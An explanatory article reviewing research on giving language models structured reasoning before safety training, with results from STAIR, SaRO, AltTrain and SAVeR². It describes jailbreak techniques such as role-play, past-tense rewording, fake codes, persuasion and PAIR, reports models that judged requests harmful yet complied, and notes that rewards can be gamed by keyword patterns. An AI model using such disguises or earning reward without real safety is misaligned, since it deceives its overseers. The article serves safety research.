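# Teaching language models to reason before safety training, and whether safety reasoning depends on general reasoning ability

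## What safety reasoning is, and the argument for teaching reasoning first

Safety reasoning is text that a language model writes before it answers, to work out whether and how a request could cause harm and how it should therefore respond. Several research groups train models to write such text. Some of their methods first teach the model to write structured steps and then train it for safety, an order that *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states most plainly. Whether this order is right depends on a few separate claims, which are often confused because researchers use the word "reasoning" in several senses.

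### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers first pre-train the network by having it predict each token in an enormous body of text and adjusting it to reduce its errors. A pre-trained model can continue nearly any document and has learned a good deal about the world. But it is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with another question if that is a plausible continuation.

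Instruction tuning teaches a language model to respond to requests. Developers collect requests with good responses and apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate those responses. They can teach safety the same way, by pairing harmful requests with refusals.

Imitation alone gives the model no examples of bad responses labelled as bad. In preference optimisation, developers provide these by training the model on pairs of responses so that the better one becomes more likely. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a second model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not require training a second model. It uses a frozen earlier copy of the language model as a baseline, and trains the current model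 to raise the probability of the better response, relative to that baseline, by more than the probability of the worse one.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example responses. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each outcome, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the check compares the final answer with the known solution. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *STAIR*) applies the idea to safety. Each prompt is labeled harmful or harmless, and a program checks whether the model's final answer is a refusal, without grading the steps that led to it. The model earns reward for refusing harmful prompts and loses reward for refusing harmless ones.

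Instruction tuning and safety training are named for their purposes, while supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning are techniques. Developers mix them freely, so the dispute about teaching reasoning first is about what should come early or late in post-training.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. These steps can help because the model computes each token from all the text so far. Each step becomes part of the input for everything after it, like a carried digit in long addition. An instruction-tuned model will often write a short chain if the user asks for one. A reasoning model is specifically trained to write a long one without being asked, usually between markers that separate it from the answer.

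### Four things that go by the name of reasoning

One element of safety reasoning is its format, the layout of the written steps. *R1-ACT* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a three-part layout in which the model restates the problem, judges whether the request is harmful and then works on the answer. *RAPO* (2026) treats a safe chain of thought as a series of pairs, each made up of a concept and a judgement of its safety. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) locates the safety risk of reasoning models in the structure of their reasoning. But a model can follow a layout and still fill it with nonsense.

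General reasoning ability is skill at solving multi-step problems. Researchers measure it with benchmarks such as GSM8K (school-level word problems), AIME (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), none of which concerns harm.

Latent safety knowledge is what a model can already recognise as harmful, whether or not it acts on that recognition. *R1-ACT* tests for it by asking the model directly whether a request has harmful intent, and by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "benign" and "harmful" as the next token.

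Whether a model acts on that knowledge needs a separate test, because a model could correctly label a request as harmful when asked to judge it, yet comply when simply given the request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) look in the network's internal activity for one pattern that tracks harmfulness and another that tracks refusal. They then artificially strengthen each pattern to see whether this changes the model's judgement of the request or only its reply.

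Suppose a user pastes in a month of a neighbour's social-media posts, gives her full name, and asks for her daily schedule, including when she leaves, when she gets back, and which evenings she spends alone. No single word in the request is alarming, but together the details would form a timetable of a private person's movements, which is what a stalker or a burglar would want. A good response declines to compile it and perhaps offers to help write the neighbour a note.

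A model without the reasoning format, asked to make a timetable from a woman's posts, answers immediately. It may refuse or comply, but it has no written step in which to work out what the posts reveal together. A model that has the format but lacks general reasoning ability writes orderly steps without connecting the clues. It lists a gym class, a school run and a late shift on Tuesdays, judges each one harmless, and misses that together they show when the house is empty. A model that lacks only the relevant knowledge makes that inference but treats the request as ordinary calendar management. A model that lacks only the disposition to act on its reasoning provides the schedule even after writing that it could help somebody stalk the woman.

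In all four cases the user can end up with the same timetable, so we can't tell what was missing from the final answer alone. But the remedies differ. More practice at mathematics might help the model that cannot connect the clues, but it is hard to see how it would help the model that sees the danger and carries on.

### The argument in four premises

The case for teaching reasoning first comes down to this:

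1. Direct refusals miss disguised harm that step-by-step analysis catches.
2. A model must be able to write usable steps before safety training can select or reward good ones.
3. General reasoning skill carries over to safety.
4. Once a model reasons, it can write its own further training data.

Premise 1 is based on a criticism of ordinary safety training. A model that has learned to open with an apology may have learned little more than which phrases call for one. *AlphaAlign* calls this habit a refusal shortcut. The neighbour request contains no such phrase. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one on bare refusals and the other on refusals preceded by reasoning steps, and then give both copies a mix of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. The premise gains support if the copy trained with reasoning steps refuses more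 of the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones.

Even then, the written steps might not affect the decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) test this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* by trying to predict the final decision from the model's internal state at the first token of its chain of thought. They also cut chains short and regenerate the rest to see whether the outcome can still change. If the model has already decided before the steps begin, premise 1 is wrong about what happens when the model answers, although training on written steps could still have improved the decision. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) bases a method on nearly the opposite idea, that the model should make the safety decision before it reasons.

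The argument for this order depends mainly on premise 2. Preference optimisation on a model's own responses, like reinforcement learning, can only promote behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. If a usable piece of safety reasoning appears with probability p in one attempt, it appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts and p at one in a thousand, that probability is under 1%, so training rarely has a usable example to promote. If p is one in five, it is about 83%. A warm-up is meant to raise p through a short first stage of fine-tuning that teaches the form of structured reasoning.

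To confirm the premise, researchers would have to show that the same safety training works with the warm-up and fails or stalls without it. They would also need a third run whose warm-up contains only harmless problems, because warm-up examples that include refusals teach safety as well as the form of reasoning, and a gain could come from either. The premise would be false if safety training succeeded on a plain instruction-tuned model with only a prompt that asks for reasoning, which is what *AlphaAlign* attempts. The warm-up might also only save time, which would make it convenient but not necessary.

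Tracing the consequences of a request takes several steps of inference, so a model that is better at inference in general ought to be better at this too. A good test would be to train a model on mathematics and code, with no safety examples, and measure whether it complies with fewer harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Comparing finished models gives much weaker evidence, because the better reasoners may also have had more safety training, or less. Contrary to premise 3, better reasoning could also make a model less safe. A stronger reasoner compiles a more accurate timetable of the neighbour's week, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) is motivated by the concern that training for reasoning can weaken the effects of earlier safety training.

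Premise 4 is largely about the effort needed to produce training examples. People write good safety reasoning slowly, and text from a stronger model may be a poor fit for the model being trained. If that model can write many chains of thought itself and keep the good ones, new examples take little extra effort. *ThinkSafe* is a recent method of this kind. It steers a model towards refusal so that the model writes out its safety reasoning, then trains the model on the result. The premise would be supported if a model did at least as well when trained on its own examples as on the same number from a stronger model, and kept improving over several rounds according to a judge that had no part in the selection. Gains that appear only when the model grades itself would count against the premise, because a model that does not recognise a request as harmful will approve its own bad answer to it.

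The meaning of "reasoning" changes between premises. Premises 1 and 2 are about the format, though premise 1 also requires the analysis inside it to be sound. Premise 3 is about general ability. Premise 4 depends on safety knowledge wherever the model has to pick out its own good examples. None of the premises covers the disposition to act, which the safety training after the warm-up has to supply. The premises are also logically independent, so someone can believe that written analysis catches disguised harm and still see no need for a separate stage to teach it.

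Model size matters as well. Most of the controlled comparisons use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). *SAVeR²* (2026) is an exception, applying safety training to a reasoning model with 671 billion. Premise 2 looks the most sensitive to size, since a large instruction-tuned model may write usable reasoning steps without being taught how.

### How researchers measure safety

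Most evaluations give the model a fixed set of prompts and grade its responses. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the standard sets, which has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Researchers use these prompts both as written and with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

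Earlier evaluations often counted any response that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker. Souly and colleagues object that a rambling or empty response helps nobody. In their method a second language model reads the prompt and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

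score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. A response that complies and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. Higher scores are worse, but some papers, including *STAIR*, report a "goodness" of 1 minus the score, so that higher is better.

The formula matters for premise 3 because it gives a model too weak to provide useful help a score close to 0, the same as a model that refuses. If general training then makes the weak model more competent without changing its willingness to comply, its StrongREJECT score gets worse.

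A simpler measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Responses are labelled by people, by a search for stock phrases, or by other models. Phrase searches are easy to run but crude. One can count condolences on a hamster's death as a refusal because the answer opens with "I'm sorry". Ri and colleagues instead have four classifier models vote, and when they need a yes-or-no label, they count a response as a refusal if at least three of the models classify it as one.

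*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the usual test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types that look like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Small edits to these produce 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, for example by replacing the process with a person. Two of the safe types concern privacy and ask about public bodies or fictional characters. A model that rightly withholds a neighbour's schedule should still give the address of the White House. Annotators sort the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

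A model that refuses every request gets perfect marks on every test made of harmful prompts, and only the harmless prompts expose it. The definitions alone fix how a few extreme models would score:

| Model | StrongREJECT score (low is good) | Refusals on XSTest's unsafe prompts (high is good) | Refusals on XSTest's safe prompts (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100% | 100% |
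| Answers everything, competently | near 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything, uselessly | near 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tells harmful from harmless and acts on it | 0 | 100% | 0% |

An XSTest figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it covers. *STAIR*'s figure, for instance, covers only the unsafe prompts and counts partial refusals as well as full ones, so over-refusal cannot lower it. Röttger and colleagues warn against reading much into a good result. Their prompts are short single questions in English, and they intend the unsafe ones as a check on the safe ones, not as a full safety test.

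Finally, these tests usually grade only the answer, not the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), for example, gives the StrongREJECT judge only the prompt and the final response. A model could describe the neighbour's whole week in its chain of thought, refuse in its final response, and still score as perfectly safe. *SAVeR²*, unusually, also assesses the safety of the reasoning.

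## Teaching a model to reason in structured steps

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, ran an experiment very close to the two-copy test that premise 1 requires. They started from the pre-trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model family. They trained one copy of each on 5,000 harmful requests answered with bare refusals, and the other on the same pool of requests with a chain of thought before each refusal. They also trained both copies on 30,000 ordinary requests. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the responses.

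### What refusal training misses

The smaller copy trained on bare refusals complied with only 3.5% of plainly worded harmful requests. Wang and colleagues then tried four disguises that the training data did not contain. Role-play prompts, which ask the model to answer as a character without rules, succeeded 45.5% of the time. Rewording the request as a question about the past succeeded 50% of the time, pretending that the conversation was in a secret code 58%, and adding a persuasive justification 92%.

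A larger model did not solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter copy did better on past-tense and persuasive prompts but worse on role-play (70% failures) and the fake code (94.5%). More examples did not reliably help either. Increasing the number of harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 lowered the smaller copy's failures on past-tense questions from 66% to 50% but raised its failures on role-play from 31.5% to 45.5%.

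Wang and colleagues blame the same kind of refusal shortcut that *AlphaAlign* describes. When they plot the network's internal activity, plain harmful requests sit well apart from harmless ones, while the disguised requests sit among the harmless. They connect this to an inequality from domain adaptation, the study of models that meet different data in use than in training:

error on new attacks ≤ error on training data + distance + λ

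The distance is how far apart the model's internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar requests are, and λ is the error that remains regardless of training. Training on more refusals of the same kind reduces the training error but may not change the distance. Wang and colleagues use the inequality informally, showing the distance in plots without calculating it.

They also argue that the refusal-trained model already has the safety knowledge it needs but fails to use it. As evidence, they sample many responses to each prompt and count the attack as failed if any response is safe. With 64 samples, the smaller copy's failures drop from 45.5% to 5% on role-play and from 92% to 32% on persuasive prompts. This way of counting is very generous, because a model that complied 95% of the time and refused the rest purely by chance would still refuse at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of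 the time. The drop shows that the model can refuse, but it is weak evidence that the model recognises the harm. The direct question that *R1-ACT* uses is a better test of that.

### What written steps add

To produce the reasoning, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines, such as to break the problem into several steps and explore more than one approach. A small Llama model checked whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and a safety classifier checked whether the answer refused the request. They threw out responses that failed either check. Before training, they removed the guidelines from the prompts so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to.

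The smaller copy trained on these chains complied with none of the plain requests or fake-code prompts, 4% of the role-play prompts, 17% of the past-tense questions and 44% of the persuasive prompts. These rates are all far below those of the copy trained on bare refusals. The reasoning copy also did better against PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until it works. PAIR succeeded on 68% of prompts with the reasoning copy and 96% with the refusal-trained copy. When Wang and colleagues added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt, PAIR's success rate fell to 14% with the reasoning copy but stayed at 96% with the refusal-trained copy.

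The other half of the test, whether the reasoning copy also refuses more harmless prompts, is less complete. On XSTest, scored so that higher is better, the paper's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gets 92% and Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 95%. The paper does not report a score for the copy trained on bare refusals, which is the one needed for the comparison.

It is also unclear whether analysis alone explains the improvement. Using a smaller training set, Wang and colleagues built up the reasoning format one part at a time. With steps alone, role-play prompts succeeded 30% of the time, barely below the 31.5% for bare refusals, although failures on the fake code fell from 50% to 2.5%. They next had the model comment on each step and give it a safety score between 0 and 1, which reduced role-play failures to 11%. One model trained this way called its own planned answer extremely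 harmful and scored it 0.0, but still wrote out the plan for a violent protest. Finally, they added a closing check in which the model looks up its lowest score and bases its answer on that, and role-play failures fell to 4.5%.

The results also depend on which model writes the reasoning chains. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the model trained on the new chains complied with 18% of plain harmful requests. The rate after training on refusals without reasoning was only 3.5%, even though every harmful example in the new data included reasoning. More detailed guidelines, covering points such as the user's intent and the role the prompt assigns to the model, reduced the 18% to 2%.

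Models can also catch disguised harm without written reasoning. Two existing methods, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, do this by changing how the network processes harmful content internally. On versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, persuasive prompts succeeded 26% of the time after training on guided reasoning, compared with 4% after representation rerouting and 2% after latent adversarial training. However, latent adversarial training led to a lower XSTest score of 80%. Representation rerouting scored 99%, though its training data included XSTest. So premise 1 is right that imitating bare refusals leaves a model open to unfamiliar disguises, but written analysis is one of several remedies.

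### The warm-up in *STAIR*

For *STAIR*, Zhang and colleagues start from two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. They draw 10,000 harmful prompts from one public dataset and 10,000 general requests from another. GPT-4o then writes a structured response to each.

Every response follows the same layout. In the first step, titled "Problem Analysis", the model works out what the user is asking and plans the remaining steps. Each of those steps has its own title and is enclosed by markers. The final answer goes in a separately marked block at the end, which contains a short refusal if the prompt is harmful. In the example of the neighbour's timetable, the model might note in the first step that the request combines a private person's name with her movements, and consider in a later step who would want to know which evenings she is alone.

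The markers also show where each step ends, so that the later stages of *STAIR* can compare one step with another instead of judging whole responses. Zhang and colleagues discard examples with faulty formatting or unsafe answers, then fine-tune each model for three passes on the just under 20,000 that remain.

They measure the effect with StrongREJECT prompts under two attacks, PAIR and a persuasive rewrite that misrepresents the request's purpose. The table gives the average "goodness" score, where higher is better, and the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that the model refuses.

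| Training | Llama, StrongREJECT | Llama, XSTest unsafe | Qwen, StrongREJECT | Qwen, XSTest unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 0.405 | 88.0% | 0.381 | 72.5% |
| None, but prompted to reason | 0.379 | 87.0% | 0.379 | 70.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.470 | 94.5% | 0.495 | 84.0% |
| Warm-up | 0.654 | 85.5% | 0.736 | 83.5% |

The jump on StrongREJECT is large for both models. In one way, the comparison favors ordinary fine-tuning, which used the full dataset of 50,000 examples, including 3,000 jailbreak prompts with refusals. The warm-up used less than half as many examples and no jailbreak prompts.

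The warm-up had much less effect on openly harmful requests. Llama's refusals on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 88% to 85.5%, a difference of five prompts out of 200 that could easily be chance. The gap of 18 prompts to ordinary fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance. On a set of 219 highly toxic prompts from real conversations, Llama refused 50.7% after either kind of training. This pattern fits premise 1, because step-by-step analysis should matter most when the harm is disguised.

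The warm-up also did little to reduce the models' usefulness. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K word problems stayed at about 86%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 72%. Qwen lost about three points after the warm-up and five after ordinary fine-tuning.

As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a method without written reasoning did well. Zhang and colleagues tested SACPO, which applies preference optimisation in two steps to balance helpfulness with safety. Llama scored 0.726 with SACPO, above its 0.654 with the warm-up, but Qwen scored only 0.558. SACPO also lowered Llama's score on a test of privacy judgement from 0.42 to 0.05, whereas the warm-up raised it to 0.79. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model refusing harmless questions about private information.

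### What the warm-up teaches besides structure

Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as giving the model a structured reasoning capability to prepare it for safety training. But half of the examples are harmful prompts with an analysis of the harm and a refusal, so the warm-up is already safety training, and we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.405 to 0.654 comes from structure.

Some of the improvement may also come from distilling the safety knowledge of GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the examples, because its reasoning chains contain its own judgements about which details of a request are suspicious. This matters less for the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because GPT-4o also wrote the short refusals used there. The two training sets differ in the reasoning before the refusals and in the responses to harmless requests, which came from an existing dataset in the ordinary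 version.

In one *STAIR* experiment, Zhang and colleagues vary the share of safety examples in the warm-up and measure StrongREJECT and AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. They find a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, which means that the content of the examples matters, because the layout is the same in every mixture. Both scores stay above those of the original model throughout, which suggests that a warm-up does not need a particular balance to be useful.

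Even a mixture with no safety examples would not isolate the effect of structure. GPT-4o received the same prompt for harmful and harmless requests, and that prompt invites it to consider during the opening analysis whether the request poses any risk. A warm-up containing only requests for recipes and essay outlines could therefore still include small safety checks. A proper control would use chains written under a prompt that never mentions risk.

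When Zhang and colleagues prompted the original Llama to reason step by step, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.1% and its score on the privacy test rose from 0.42 to 0.70, so the model could evidently produce useful steps. But its score on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, fell slightly, and the share of stereotype-related prompts it refused fell from 87% to 65%. This suggests that ordinary steps do not protect a model against jailbreaks if it has not been trained on what to look for.

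### The same prompts with and without steps

Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a tighter comparison in *SaRO*. They fine-tune pre-trained models on 8,000 general prompts and 2,505 safety prompts. For what they call a reasoning-style warm-up, GPT-4o writes a chain that rephrases the request, checks it against safety policies, and then reflects on the analysis and corrects it. A control model learns from the same prompts with answers only, so it sees as many harmful requests and refusals.

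For Llama-3-8B, PAIR attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time against the control and 35.2% after the warm-up. On WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the success rate fell from 39.8% to 23.4%. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 14.6% to 7.8%. Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern, with PAIR success falling from 58.8% to 43.9% and over-refusal from 9.6% to 3.7%. Among the jailbreak sets, the success rate rose only on Salad-Bench with Llama, from 13.6% to 14.4%.

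This result is the best support for premise 1 among these experiments. With the warm-up, the model caught more disguised harm and refused fewer harmless prompts, and the number of safety examples cannot explain the difference.

However, this design doesn't separate the effect of general structure from that of safety content. Mou and colleagues also trained a model on the 8,000 general prompts with answers only, and PAIR succeeded against it 85.2% of the time. Adding safety prompts lowered that rate to 76.8%, and adding steps for both kinds of prompt lowered it to 35.2%. They did not train a model on the general prompts alone with steps. If that model had also resisted PAIR, structure would explain the improvement, whereas a rate still near 85% would point to the policy checks written into the chains.

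Prompting models to follow the same steps without training them on those steps did not work. Mou and colleagues gave existing models the prompt that GPT-4o had used to write the chains. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 47.7% to 61.5%. Its success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed about the same, but that model refused 22.2% of harmless prompts, up from 15.9%. PAIR still succeeded more than 80% of the time against their control model when it was given the same prompt.

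They also tested whether the text of a chain can change an answer. They took the chains that the warmed-up Llama had written for 200 harmful requests and pasted them into the input of pre-trained models with no safety training. One of these, Llama-3-8B, gave harmful responses every time without the chains, but with them it did so for 2.5% of the direct requests and 16.5% of the adversarial ones. The contrast is probably a little exaggerated, since in Mou and colleagues' main results the same model responded harmfully to 61% of the full set of direct requests. Written safety reasoning can clearly steer what follows it. But a chain that already labels a request harmful is a strong cue for any model that continues text, and the experiment doesn't show whether the warmed-up model's answer was determined before it wrote the chain.

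The two groups disagree about what changes inside the network. Wang and colleagues' plots show that reasoning training separates disguised attacks from harmless requests. Mou and colleagues plot their own models' representations of the input and find that the two kinds of request are, if anything, more mixed after the warm-up than after ordinary safety training. They conclude that the benefit comes from the extra text the model writes, not from a better initial representation of the request. The groups used different data and methods for their plots, which may fully explain the disagreement, but so far neither set of plots can settle how reasoning training works.

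The warmed-up Llama wrote longer answers, averaging 431 tokens on a general conversation test, compared with 154 for the control. Mou and colleagues then had several chains written for each training prompt and kept only the shortest. This reduced the average answer to 255 tokens. PAIR's success rate rose only from 35.2% to 37.8%, so most of the protection did not depend on long chains.

The model still answers many harmful requests after the warm-up. In a sample of 200 adversarial prompts, the warmed-up Llama mentioned the relevant safety policy in 154 of its reasoning chains. Mou and colleagues follow the warm-up with preference optimisation that favours chains in which the model reflects on safety early. After this second stage, the model mentioned the policy in 198 chains, and the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 23.4% to 13.8%.

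Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct still did better than the warmed-up model on every jailbreak set, and better than the model after both stages on most of them. PAIR succeeded against it only 6% of the time. Meta's model had far more extensive training, so the comparison doesn't test the warm-up as a technique. It does show that a model can resist these particular jailbreaks without writing out safety reasoning, though Meta's model also refused twice as many of XSTest's harmless prompts.

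### Taking the structure apart

A warm-up usually gives structure to a model that lacks it, but In and colleagues, in *Reasoning Structure Matters*, study models that already write long chains of reasoning and argue that these chains have the wrong structure. Their models include distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Such models can judge almost perfectly whether a request is harmful when asked, yet they usually comply when given a harmful request. In and colleagues attribute this to training on mathematics and code, which teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it, with no step at which it might decline. One small reasoning model, told to check for harm first, wrote that a sexist email about a colleague would be unethical and then drafted one because the user had asked.

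Their method, AltTrain, inserts a judgement between understanding and solving. A training chain has three parts:

- **Problem understanding** is the first sentence of a chain written by DeepSeek-R1.
- **Harmfulness assessment** is one sentence by GPT-4o, stating whether the request is harmful and why.
- **Conditional reasoning** depends on the verdict. For a harmful request it is a stock sentence saying that no further thought is needed, and for a harmless one it is the rest of DeepSeek-R1's chain followed by the answer.

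The dataset has only about 1,000 examples, roughly 900 of them harmful, and training an 8-billion-parameter model on it takes about an hour on a single graphics card. For the distilled Llama of that size, average compliance with harmful prompts fell from 83.5% to 4.8%. Its average score on mathematics and coding went from 58.1% to 59.8%, so the model kept its general ability. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 14%, and the smallest model refused 69.6% of them after training.

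Next, In and colleagues removed each part from the training chains in turn. The table shows the results first for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, then for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version.

| Training chains | Complies with harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 14.3% / 4.8% | 31.6% / 14.0% | 69.5% / 59.8% |
| No problem understanding | 1.7% / 1.6% | 20.4% / 14.0% | 70.5% / 56.3% |
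| No harmfulness assessment | 31.5% / 15.6% | 18.8% / 19.8% | 71.5% / 59.4% |
| No conditional reasoning | 8.5% / 4.1% | 45.2% / 18.0% | 64.7% / 59.3% |
| All parts, stock sentence reworded | 12.5% / 5.6% | 20.4% / 10.4% | 68.3% / 59.9% |

In and colleagues conclude that every part is essential, but the evidence is firm only for the harmfulness assessment. Without it, compliance with harmful prompts more than doubled in the Qwen version and more than tripled in the Llama version.

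Removing the problem-understanding step made both models safer. Still, In and colleagues keep the step because removing it hurts general reasoning, but that happened only in the Llama version, whose average score fell by 3.5 points. One of the four benchmarks in that average is a competition with 30 problems, so four more wrong answers there would account for nearly all of the drop. Conditional reasoning helped the Qwen version avoid over-refusal and keep its mathematical ability, but made little difference to Llama.

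The last row shows that rewording one stock sentence, without changing its meaning, moved the Qwen version's over-refusal by 11 points. Several of the other differences in the table are no bigger than that, which limits how far the figures can be trusted.

How much the model needs to analyse is also uncertain. In and colleagues compare AltTrain with another dataset of 1,000 examples, in which the whole chain is a one-sentence stock statement that the model should not answer. With this dataset, the Qwen version complied with 6.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 14.3% for AltTrain, at about the same rate of over-refusal, but its score on mathematics and coding fell from 72.6% to 55.8%. For the Llama version, AltTrain was better on all three measures. The one-sentence chains improved safety far more than SafeChain, a set of 40,000 full-length chains from DeepSeek-R1 that keep the old structure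 and that a classifier had passed as safe. The Llama version trained on SafeChain complied with 71.6% of harmful prompts.

The choice of writer mattered less here than for Wang and colleagues. When open models with about 70 billion parameters wrote the harmfulness assessments instead of GPT-4o, compliance changed by less than five points. This makes sense because each assessment is a single sentence, and nearly any capable model can judge an openly harmful request.

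The balance of harmful and harmless examples had the largest effect. With no harmless examples in the dataset, both versions refused about 84% of harmless prompts. With 100, over-refusal fell to 31.6% for Qwen and 14% for Llama, and tripling the whole dataset lowered it to 2.4% for both without reducing safety. But when 500 of the 1,000 examples were harmless, both versions complied with more than 73% of harmful prompts, not far below the level before training. This is probably because each harmless example contains a full reasoning chain from DeepSeek-R1, while each harmful one contains only a few sentences, so at equal numbers most of the text the model learns to imitate is ordinary problem solving.

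Half of the prompts in *STAIR*'s warm-up are also harmless, yet the warm-up worked. It had twenty times as many examples, its harmful prompts came with full analyses, and its models had not first learned to solve every problem they were given. Any of these could explain the difference. The three-part structure was the same in every mixture In and colleagues tested, but compliance with harmful prompts ranged from about 2% to over 73%.

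## Whether the warm-up stage is necessary

A warm-up can teach a model to write structured safety reasoning, but the safety training that follows may not depend on it. If the warm-up is necessary, safety training fails without it, however long it runs. If it is helpful but not necessary, safety training works either way, but the warm-up makes the finished model safer or less likely to refuse harmless requests. The warm-up might instead only reduce the amount of training needed to reach an equally good model. Comparing runs with and without a warm-up can distinguish these cases only if both runs continue until neither improves further.

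### Why reinforcement learning needs some early successes

Several methods follow the warm-up with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more or less likely depending on its advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

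Suppose a model responds eight times to a disguised harmful request. It refuses once, which scores 1, and complies seven times, which scores 0. The refusal has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the other responses about −0.4, so training pushes the model towards refusing. If the model refuses all eight times or complies all eight times, every score equals the average and it learns nothing from that prompt.

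With pass-or-fail scores, a prompt is therefore useful only when some attempts pass and others fail. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance of this happening in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

| Success rate of a single attempt | Chance that eight attempts have mixed results |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model learns from about one prompt in 13. Learning is slow at this rate, but each success makes the next a little more likely, so training can still get started. The model needs outside help only if it almost never succeeds. The last row shows the opposite danger, that a very thorough warm-up can make all the attempts come out the same. Graded scores reduce both problems, because one failed attempt can still score higher than another.

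Early successes are also more common in safety than in mathematics. A model that can't solve an equation will hardly ever guess the answer, but a model given a harmful request basically either refuses or complies, and instruction-tuned models refuse often. In the AlphaAlign experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct withstood about a third of PAIR attacks and 96% of plain harmful requests before any extra training. So if the score depends only on whether the model refuses, training has plenty of successful responses to reinforce. Good safety reasoning may be much rarer, but that hinders training only if the reasoning counts towards the score.

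### The hundred examples in *SAVeR²*

The reasoning does count in *SAVeR²*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues. They start with reasoning models and warm them up on just 100 harmful prompts. A stronger reasoning model writes the example responses, each of which assesses the request, identifies the malicious intent, justifies that judgement, refuses, and redirects the user to something safe. A response to the request for the neighbour's timetable would name stalking as a likely purpose, explain which details point to it, decline, and perhaps suggest that the user write to her.

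In the reinforcement learning that follows, GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the response is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. A model that rarely assesses safety in its reasoning will score badly at first even if it refuses.

Sun and colleagues repeated the training without a warm-up on their smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. The rest of the method, including a gradient correction meant to protect general reasoning ability, stayed the same. They report the training reward at three points:

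| Reinforcement learning steps | Reward with warm-up | Reward without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.748 | 0.422 |
| 60 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.887 | 0.719 |

The model without a warm-up learned steadily, so the training did not need one to get started. But after 100 steps it still had not reached the reward that the warmed-up model had after 20. By that measure, warming up on a hundred examples saved at least 80 steps. That is a large saving for so few examples, particularly at the scale of the group's 671-billion-parameter model, whose training took 500 steps on 1,024 chips. It is unclear whether the slower run would have caught up, because both rewards were still rising at step 100 and the gap had widened again since step 60.

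The comparison reports only training rewards and gives no safety scores for the model that had no warm-up. Reward is a poor substitute for those scores because the warm-up teaches the pattern that earns it. A model could earn the reward by writing "assess" and "identify" in the right places without becoming any harder to jailbreak.

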